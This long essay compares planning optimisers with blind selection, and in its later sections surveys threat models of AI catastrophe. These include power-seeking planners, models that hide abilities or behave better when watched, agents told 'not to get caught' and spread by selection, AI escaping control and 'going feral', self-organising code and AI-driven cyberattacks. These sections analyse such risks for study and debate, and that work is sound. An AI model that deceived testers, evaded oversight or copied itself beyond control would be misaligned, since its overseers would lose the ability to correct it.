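Natural selection might have a partial substitute for prediction. Watson (2016) argues in *Why evolution may be smarter than we thought* that evolution can become better at evolving in the same way that a neural network becomes better at solving problems. A network learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between its units in whichever direction increases reward. Genes are also connected, since some switch others on or off, and selection changes these connections in whichever direction increases fitness. Watson and his colleagues found in computer models that the two processes have the same capacity for learning.

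His example is the length of an animal's limbs. If a separate mutation controls each leg, a four-legged animal needs four mutations to become taller, and the stages in between leave it lopsided. If each mutation has a one in a million chance of occurring, the chance that all four occur together is one in 10²⁴. But if past selection has linked the legs so that they change length together, a single one-in-a-million mutation is enough. This linkage removes the fitness valley without any organism having foresight.

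NASA's engineers gave their antenna program a similar advantage by making the arms identical. On Watson's account, selection can produce such a constraint by itself, over a long history of environments in which legs of equal length were useful. This partly answers the objection that blind search succeeds only when people have set up the problem well. It also means the formulas for the spread of a single gene underestimate how well an old lineage can adapt, because they leave out how useful its new mutations are likely to be.

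Watson calls this process smart, and by a behavioural definition of intelligence he could be right. He also says clearly that it involves no thinking ahead. The linked legs contain information about past environments, but no part of the lineage represents a taller animal or chooses a mutation in order to produce one. Natural selection is therefore an optimiser that can learn from experience without planning.

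The learning works only while new problems resemble old ones. A link between the lengths of the front and hind legs helps a lineage whose surroundings favour greater height, but it would have hindered the ancestors of the kangaroo, which needed long hind legs and short front ones.

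## What AI systems in use show

In 2026, AI systems that can propose an approach, predict whether it will work and revise it moved on from test questions to unsolved mathematics and everyday research. Records of this work show what these planners can do on problems that were not designed as experiments. But companies mostly publish their successes, and nobody gave a blind search the same problems and computing budget, so the records can show that a planner reached a result but not that only a planner could have.

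### A faster method, and a proof that none is faster

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.371339, according to *Matrix Multiplication*, a reference page on the problem. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found methods with exponents as close to 2.25 as anyone likes. On 24 November OpenAI published the model's proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25.

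These two achievements are very different. Anyone can check a faster method by counting its steps and verifying its answers, so selection can find one, as AlphaEvolve did for 4×4 grids. But *Matrix Multiplication* notes a proof that even broad generalisations of the older methods can't get below about 2.3078, so a search confined to that family would never have reached 2.25, however long it ran.

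As Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, a method gives only an upper bound, because it shows how much arithmetic is enough. Failed attempts to find a faster method don't give a lower bound. For 2×2 grids in arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, a standard scheme with six multiplications takes 72 yes-or-no choices to specify, 12 for each multiplication, so there are 2⁷² schemes, or about 5 × 10²¹. If a search tried a billion billion of them without success, thousands of times as many would remain. Trying them all would show whether six multiplications are enough for this one size, but the exponent describes how the work grows over all sizes, and there are infinitely many.

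OpenAI's proof works by contradiction and covers every method at once. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, algebraic identities would exist for compressing many such networks into one. The compressed network would be smaller than any network for the task can be, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

Blind search could still have found this proof in principle. A proof is a finite text that a program such as Lean can check, so a machine that wrote out every possible text and checked each one would eventually find it. It would be searching through proofs instead of methods. But the preprint is 111 pages long, and checking gives less guidance than the clicks of the lock did, because Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it leads towards the theorem.

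The theorem limits planners and non-planners equally. Multiplying two grids with 1,024 rows and columns each takes about 1.07 billion multiplications with the school method and about 282 million with Strassen's, going by the figures in Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. The proof implies that no method, however intelligent its designer, can use fewer than about 3 million multiplications and divisions, even if additions are not counted.

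The proof also contained a result that OpenAI had not announced. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one intermediate step was a new lower bound on finding repeats in a list. It shows that the number of logic gates needed must grow faster than the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says researchers had sought this type of result since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the theorem about matrices, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). A measure of optimisation power that ranked outcomes only by progress on matrices would not count the bound.

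### One prompt or ten thousand agents

How much of this success came from reasoning, and how much from making many attempts and checking them? OpenAI's other results differ enormously in the number of attempts. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most came from a single prompt. The average solution took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments a language model produces.

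A month earlier, the model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing some 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is between 6,500 and 130,000 times as much text as the average October result needed.

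Picking the best of many independent attempts can't explain much of this. Suppose the 10,000 agents had worked separately and a perfect checker had picked out the only correct proof. That choice would have supplied at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13, bits of optimisation power. Getting a 166-page proof from random text would take vastly more, so nearly all of the optimisation had to come from what each agent was already likely to write. Lean was also not used until the agents had produced the proof, when another model spent 17 hours translating it into a form that Lean could check.

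But the agents didn't work separately. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes groups of agents that could communicate and run code. If they kept only the promising partial results, selection could have contributed at every stage, as with the lock that clicks, and its total contribution could be far above 13 bits. The published figures don't separate selection's contribution from that of reasoning.

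*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians who believe the AI's proof is correct say they learned very little from it. Similarly, Thompson couldn't fully explain how his evolved circuit worked. But this doesn't show that blind search produced the proof, because planners can write unreadable proofs too.

The October results are better evidence of reasoning, because a single agent with three hours can't rely on thousands of others. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count. Checking cases one by one can find a counterexample, but it can't prove that something holds in infinitely many cases. An agent could still have tried and abandoned many approaches in its three hours. If it chose among them by predicting which would work, it was planning, but the manuscripts alone don't show whether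 it did.

OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat the claim that single agents solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until outsiders can repeat it with the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company has not released data on which problems the model couldn't solve. Without that data, it's hard to tell whether the unsolved problems were harder or were of a kind that suits some other method.

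Much of the model's skill came from training, which involved no planning for any of the proofs, so even a perfect record of the reasoning would not show where the skill came from. The three hours of reasoning contributed only what the trained model could not have written straight away.

### Planners that devise blind procedures

Planners often produce procedures that anyone can then follow without planning. On 26 October OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical expression. The disproof gives a new method for finding them, which a machine can follow without understanding it. Trying every combination doubles the work with each extra variable. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new method's work grows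 more slowly than any fixed percentage per variable, though the method is not fast enough to settle whether P equals NP.

People and machines divide the work of factoring in the same way. Some encryption is secure only if nobody can recover two large primes from their product. In 2020 researchers recovered the primes from an 829-bit product.

Dividing by one prime after another would be hopeless, since the smaller prime can be about 415 bits long. Modern factoring programs look instead for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the product. A small example is 1,649:

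1. 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
2. Therefore (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80².
3. 41 × 43 is 1,763, which leaves 114, so 114² and 80² also leave the same remainder.
4. The difference 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

For an 829-bit number, the program has to collect a huge quantity of suitable remainders before some of them combine into squares. It collects them mechanically, without a plan.

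The program works only because mathematicians first understood why such squares reveal factors. They could then leave nearly all the work to an unintelligent tool.

### A forecaster with no goal of its own

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a neural network that learned from past weather to predict where a storm will go and how strong it will be. It doesn't plan, yet it can do better than tools that experts built from their understanding of the weather. Google DeepMind compared it with the European ensemble, a leading system that simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. The network predicted storms' paths five days ahead about as accurately as the ensemble did three and a half days ahead. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted the network during the 2025 season.

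Neither the ensemble nor the network plans, so the comparison was between two ways of making a forecaster. Scientists worked out the equations behind the ensemble, while training found the regularities that the network uses. The network predicted storm paths better, but people planned its training, and it learned partly from weather records that physical models had helped to reconstruct.

The DeepMind model has no preference about where a storm goes. Forecasting a storm's path suits this kind of system because similar questions recur, there are decades of records to learn from, and the right answer is known within days. Evacuating a million people is a different task because it requires choosing among actions whose effects depend on roads, hospitals and what people believe. Evacuation planners use the Hurricane Center's forecasts as one input, and the model replaces only part of the work.

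### Success by type of task

Planners also perform unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research work without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives further rates for broad categories of work from August to October.

| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
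|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These success rates come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they aren't a fair sample of research. The rates are also rising quickly. Between March and October, they rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

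The longer tasks succeeded more often than the arithmetic in the battery example would suggest. If every hour of work succeeded or failed independently, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46 per cent would fall to about 21 per cent. The agents may have noticed and repaired some of their own mistakes, or researchers may have handed over long tasks only when they were fairly routine.

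Agents still perform much worse on real work than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. Mathematics with a proof checker is also clear-cut and marked by machine, so the October results are a poor guide to how well the same model would choose a research topic. TechRadar lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

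### Why one scale may not be enough

Because these rates are so uneven, any overall score for the agents depends on how much each task counts. A hypothetical rival that succeeded half the time both at monitoring training runs and at writing the code that serves models would average 50 per cent under any weighting. OpenAI's agents would beat it with 52 per cent if the two tasks counted equally, but would fall behind with 43 per cent if writing the code counted twice as much as monitoring.

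In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but argue that any way of listing and weighting all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary. For any formula that scores a system's intelligence, another that is about as plausible would give a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects and liable to errors that few people would make. Neither a foolish mistake nor a high IQ score therefore proves whether a system has general intelligence.

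People's abilities are limited too. They can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in interstellar space. On this account, ranking every other system by what people do well treats one species' needs as the standard.

The choice of reference machine raised the same difficulty for Legg and Hutter's formula. But the exact weights don't matter when one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, because it ranks higher under any sensible weighting. The usual definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming people in virtually every domain, comes close to this condition. At present, neither planners nor non-planners do at least as well as the other kind at every task. OpenAI's model is ahead on open problems in mathematics, while a network that doesn't plan is among the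 best predictors of hurricanes' paths, so which kind has the higher ceiling may depend on the task.

### Slow effects on the world

If planners are now so capable, one might expect them to have larger effects. The economist Noah Smith argues in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that machines smarter than people have arrived but people still live basically the same lives. Productivity growth has been fairly good but not amazing.

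One possible reason is diminishing returns to intelligence. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that trained people are already close to the smallest possible error in many tasks and predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at forecasting events such as elections. Clifford Sosin adds that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts without contact with reality.

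Such a limit could arise from chaos. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then makes the forecast useful for two more days, but gaining 20 days means cutting the error about a thousandfold. Reasoning about the same measurements cannot supply the missing precision. Yet weather is a standard example of chaos, and the hurricane model still improved on decades of physical modelling, so the best that people have done is not necessarily the best possible.

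The main reply is that institutions, rather than a ceiling on intelligence, explain the slow effects. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other frictions. A drug that an AI designed in an afternoon would still need trials, approval and a factory, so economic statistics would show how quickly firms and regulators act, which has little to do with how good the best possible design is. Mathematical results can also take time to find uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could put some of those ideas to use.

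This reply is right about the statistics, but it could excuse almost any disappointing result. It is easier to test in fields where nobody needs permission and a machine can check the answer, because friction should matter little there and a low ceiling should make results stop improving. Mathematics is such a field, and results there improved very quickly in 2026. Election forecasting also needs no factory or regulator, and it is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because their prediction about it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

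Smith expects large gains even if machines never become much more intelligent than people. One of his examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Smith thinks AI could produce such knowledge faster by watching a factory through sensors, suggesting many small changes and keeping those that work. He attributes this advantage to speed and the ability to handle huge amounts of data, not to raw intelligence. This process is close to selection with well-informed guesses, so a good part of what planners add to the economy could come from running more trials.

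## Whether an optimiser that does not plan could cause a catastrophe

A process can do enormous damage without having the highest ceiling. In the fourteenth century, plague bacteria, which can't plan, killed at least a third of the people in Europe. Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe assume that the AI plans. If that assumption is wrong, people may be looking for danger in the wrong systems.

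In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out one of the most detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a planner whose goals differ from what its makers intended could try to get these things at people's expense. If people deploy such systems because they are useful, and can't correct them in time, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

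A planner that expects people to stop it has a reason to deceive them, so researchers test whether models hide their abilities or behave better when they think someone is watching. A process without beliefs or plans would pass these tests even if it were dangerous.

### Fast replicators

David Krueger, who coined the term "convergent rationality thesis", doesn't think an AI has to be very rational to threaten humanity. A sufficiently powerful replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself, could also threaten it. In his view, intelligence is only one of the features that allow one form of life to outcompete another.

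His extreme example is "grey goo", a hypothetical substance that could use any matter on Earth to double its quantity every minute. Leaving aside how it would move around, he reckoned that it would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day. At that rate, one gram would grow to more than the mass of the Earth in 93 doublings, or about an hour and a half. But only the goo at the edge touches fresh material. To reach the far side of the planet, 20,000 kilometres away, within a day, the edge would have to advance at about 230 metres per second, nearly the speed of an airliner. At walking pace it would take more than five months, and people would have time to respond.

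Rohin Shah replied that intelligence is the main thing to worry about, because AI developers are trying very hard to make systems more intelligent and aren't trying to make systems that copy themselves as fast as possible. He also objected that the warning gave him nothing to act on, since many things could in principle outcompete people. He compared the worry to the idea that aliens had buried a weapon that would explode tomorrow.

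Krueger answered that developers compete to make systems that excel at narrow, profitable tasks, as well as intelligent systems. He was also somewhat concerned that AI systems operating in the real world without a fixed task might accidentally create replicators, and that people might not notice soon enough. He thought this should make people more suspicious of systems that look harmless.

Shah's first point is good evidence about what developers will build on purpose, but a replicator could also arise by accident, as the plague did. A program is still unlikely to become a replicator by accident, because almost no random program copies itself. The chance is presumably higher for AI agents, because they can already write and run programs. But Krueger didn't identify a particular system that was likely to do this, so Shah's second objection stands.

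### One overwhelming skill

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong described a different danger, a system that is brilliant at one thing and barely competent at everything else. He gave each imaginary system a score out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplied the three scores to get its power. He then supposed that the following systems were equally hard to build.

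| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful of the three. Armstrong also supposed that different skills combine badly, so a social specialist joined to a spatial one would score only 21, 21 and 5. Their combined power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.

Armstrong chose these numbers to show what could happen, and changing them can change the result. If the specialist's two weak scores fall from 5 to 3, its power drops to 900, below the generalist's. If either score falls to zero, the specialist has no power. This fits Armstrong's conclusion that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum" of general intelligence rather than none.

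One reply in the discussion was that a narrow system can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. For example, a system with the goal of making paperclips but poor at mining and research might be easy to stop. A commenter objected that a system needs only enough power to kill everyone, and power beyond that makes little difference. Another argued that a human user can supply whatever general intelligence a narrow tool lacks.

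Evolution gives some evidence against Armstrong's assumption that specialists are the better investment. One commenter asked why, if they were, evolution hadn't produced a species for every niche that people now fill by learning a trade, such as chemical engineering. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide but accepted that people do very well with some general ability. He attributed this to how much a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve.

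He had also argued that AI had made great progress in narrow fields and very little in general intelligence. That was a fair description in 2014, but general-purpose models now solve open problems in mathematics and write much of the world's new software. General ability seems easier to achieve than he feared. His warning requires only that a dangerous narrow system could arrive before a dangerous general one, which is still possible.

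A narrow system may still plan. Armstrong's social specialist, for example, would presumably plan how to win people over. A tool that only designed weapons might not need to plan, and the theorem that general agents must contain a world model wouldn't apply to it. But someone would have to build the weapon and decide to use it, so the catastrophe would still involve a human planner.

### A short program for getting paperclips

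The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues that the danger lies in strongly optimised results, whatever produces them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical language model that has no wants, no memory between answers and only about ten seconds of coherent thought per answer. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it prints a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

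The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. But one copy of the model might also have identified poor coordination between the copies and written code to give later copies the time remaining. Another might have added a shared record of results, and the best-organised group of programs might then have shut down the rest. The model would have stayed the same while the programs around it improved and became a powerful agent.

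Veedrac argues that optimising hard enough over a wide enough range makes dangerous things accessible, and that an agent is merely the usual means of using them. A nuclear weapon, for instance, is highly optimised but isn't an agent.

A commenter objected that many extremely optimised results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous abilities, but the result is just a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because there are so few ways for it to vary, whereas a baseball optimised hard enough for speed would end the world. The commenter then suggested that extreme optimisation is dangerous because people can survive only within narrow ranges of oxygen, sunlight and many other quantities, and pushing anything to an extreme is likely to move some of these outside their range. Chess tablebases support Veedrac's qualification, because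 they are perfect but limited to 64 squares, and they are harmless.

Another commenter doubted that the ability to find good actions could be separated so neatly from being an agent, since an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. He found the essay more like a story than an argument. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its steps one at a time, as needed, and that being able to think of a good next step is different from taking it.

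Veedrac's model plans, by the definition used in this comparison. It estimates what the program would do and offers the program because it would probably produce paperclips. The story therefore shows how a system without lasting goals of its own could be dangerous, but not that a system without intelligence could be. Veedrac also expects the destruction to involve agents, because very few other things could destroy humanity so reliably.

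The essay does challenge the search for hidden motives, since this model has none. The owner protected everyone by reading the program before running it. One commenter predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and AI agents now routinely run code they have just written.

### Selection among AI systems

Veedrac's programs improve partly by selection, and selection might also act on AI systems as a whole. The biologist Richard Lewontin showed that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies use different systems, base new versions on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds.

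Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths, and the habit can spread without any lion understanding why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that an AI that takes people's jobs may not be aware of what a human is.

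In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options, so they tend to get better results, and other companies copy them.

A small advantage can be enough if generations are short. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents have the looser rule and leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. They become the majority after 49 generations, which takes less than a year if a generation lasts a week, but about 1,200 years if it lasts 25 years, as in people.

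Remmelt Ellen, another writer on AI safety, thinks programmers underestimate evolution because they picture it as a computer algorithm they could replace with a better one. Nobody can replace evolution in the physical world. Whatever causes its own continued existence tends to persist, whether it is hardware or software. Ellen also denies that this kind of evolution must be slow or dumb. Computers can send code across the planet in seconds, and new variants would come mainly from learning inside the AI systems rather than from random errors.

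The claim about speed is sound, since natural selection is already fast in microbes. But if AI systems work out the better designs and selection only spreads them, the process combines both kinds of optimisation, as AlphaEvolve does, and doesn't show what blind optimisation could do alone.

Ellen extends the argument to a single AI that controls everything. It would still consist of many parts, and those best at getting maintained and copied would become more common. Ellen expects these parts to eventually create conditions that suit machines and kill people. But selection can act only on differences that copies inherit. Ellen accepts that computers can easily correct copying errors, and an AI could also check each new part against a master design. The AI would have to let some things change to learn, so the argument depends on whether it could block harmful changes while allowing useful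 ones.

### Dogs, wolves and strays

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They reply to Hendrycks that dog breeding also meets them, and has produced many gentle and obedient animals. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but when people control which animals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want. At present people also decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, so they are domesticated in this sense.

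Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They accept that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

In the example of the two rules, domestication works only if testers find and remove more than about 9 per cent of the agents with the looser rule in each generation. If they remove 10 per cent, every 100 such agents become 110 × 0.9 = 99 in the next generation, relative to the others, and they slowly disappear. If the agents get better at hiding and testers catch only 5 per cent, every 100 become 104.5 instead, and the agents with the looser rule are the majority after 105 generations. With these numbers,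 Hendrycks is right if testers catch less than about 9 per cent, and Boudry and Friederich are right if they catch more.

Boudry and Friederich think the argument that AI systems will hide their selfishness from testers risks being circular, because only a system that is already selfish has selfishness to hide. This objection seems weak, since selection always works on variants that already exist, and a tendency to hide things could first appear by accident in training. Their stronger objection is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers responding effectively, and they say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

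Boudry and Friederich also quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which points to a weakness in their comparison. A customer who sees that an AI agent has finished a job may not see which rules it broke, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, though some of their crops, such as potatoes, occasionally turned poisonous.

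Domestication is also incomplete in dogs. In a shorter essay also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that dogs still bite and resist going to the vet because breeders started with wolves. He thinks AI developers should aim for systems without any trace of a self-preservation instinct, which could be easier because AI systems don't descend from wild animals.

All three writers agree that the danger would be grave if very intelligent AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed to survive. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", but they suspect that even these systems would direct their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Selection might then explain how dangerous systems came to exist, but the systems doing the damage would be planners.

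### More attacks and cleverer attacks

British evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous through scale rather than ingenuity. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency's head, Richard Horne, says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that AI has not created new ways to attack, but lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale that was once unimaginable.

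A week later, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It was the hardest such test the institute had built. Two of OpenAI's newest models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, while an older model never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the newer models did "original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen before.

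The findings are compatible because they concern different attackers and different targets. Criminals mostly used cheap open models, or other models through resold access, and they could pick the most neglected networks. If one network in a hundred has an old, known weakness, an attacker who tries a thousand should find about ten without inventing a new method. The institute's models had to attack a single well-defended network, where repeating familiar methods might never have worked.

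The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error put the models further inside than intended. The older model's failures suggest that ability mattered, though it might have succeeded occasionally with far more attempts.

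Neither finding compares planners with non-planners. The criminals' tools were AI agents, and the tested models formed hypotheses and adapted when they met unfamiliar problems. Nobody reported trying a blind search on the same network. However, the rise in ordinary attacks shows that attackers can succeed without new ideas when targets are weak and attempts take few resources, and a replicator without intelligence could exploit the same conditions.

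The distinction between scale and ingenuity may also not last long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per successful run was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If original research becomes that cheap outside the laboratory, attackers will be able to buy large amounts of it.

### Planners against replicators

A replicator that can't plan can cause a catastrophe before defenders who can plan defeat it. Smallpox is the best example of such defenders succeeding. The virus couldn't foresee vaccination or move to another species, and health workers learned to trace each case and vaccinate the people around it. But the World Health Organization didn't declare it eradicated until 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the virus killed hundreds of millions of people in that time.

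An epidemic grows as long as each case leads to more than one other on average. If each would normally lead to five, defenders must prevent more than four of those five to make the epidemic shrink, by vaccinating people or keeping them apart. Even though the virus doesn't plan, they have to act on most of a population, and knowing the remedy isn't enough to do that.

Delay is often the bigger problem. If cases double every five days, there will be about 1,000 times as many after 50 days and about a million times as many after 100. A mediocre measure on day 50 could therefore save more lives than a much better one on day 100.

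Something like this happened with Covid-19. Scientists designed one of the first vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination began only in December, after trials and manufacturing. By then more than 1.5 million people had died, by official counts. Hendrycks notes that better preparation would have saved many lives, but that people are often not inclined to think about uncommon risks. The virus also had a huge number of chances to mutate, and some new variants spread even among people who were already immune to earlier ones.

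Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread too fast for people to respond. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It found them by trying addresses at random. Planning in advance still worked, because Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier and the computers that had it were safe.

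Slammer is an imperfect example of a non-planner, because a person wrote it. Boudry makes this point about computer viruses in general and adds that they often don't mutate. Slammer didn't mutate, so a single patch was enough to stop it permanently, whereas a virus that infects people can outlast a vaccine by mutating.

These examples were catastrophes, but none came close to ending humanity. A disease that kills its hosts quickly tends to run out of them, and scattered survivors are hard to reach. This protection can fail. A skin fungus has contributed to the decline of about 500 species of amphibians, some 90 of which are probably extinct. The fungus persists as vulnerable species disappear because it can also live on species that it doesn't kill. Frogs couldn't plan a defence, but people could, and they have kept some species alive in captivity, including the Panamanian golden frog.

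So being able to plan gives defenders a great advantage over a replicator that can't plan, provided that they prepare beforehand or notice it early enough. Tests for deception won't detect it, because it has no intentions to uncover. Doctors find epidemics by counting cases, and network operators noticed Slammer because it flooded their connections with traffic. If an AI system became an accidental replicator of the kind Krueger fears, people would probably also notice it first by its scale, such as the number of copies running or the computing power they were using.
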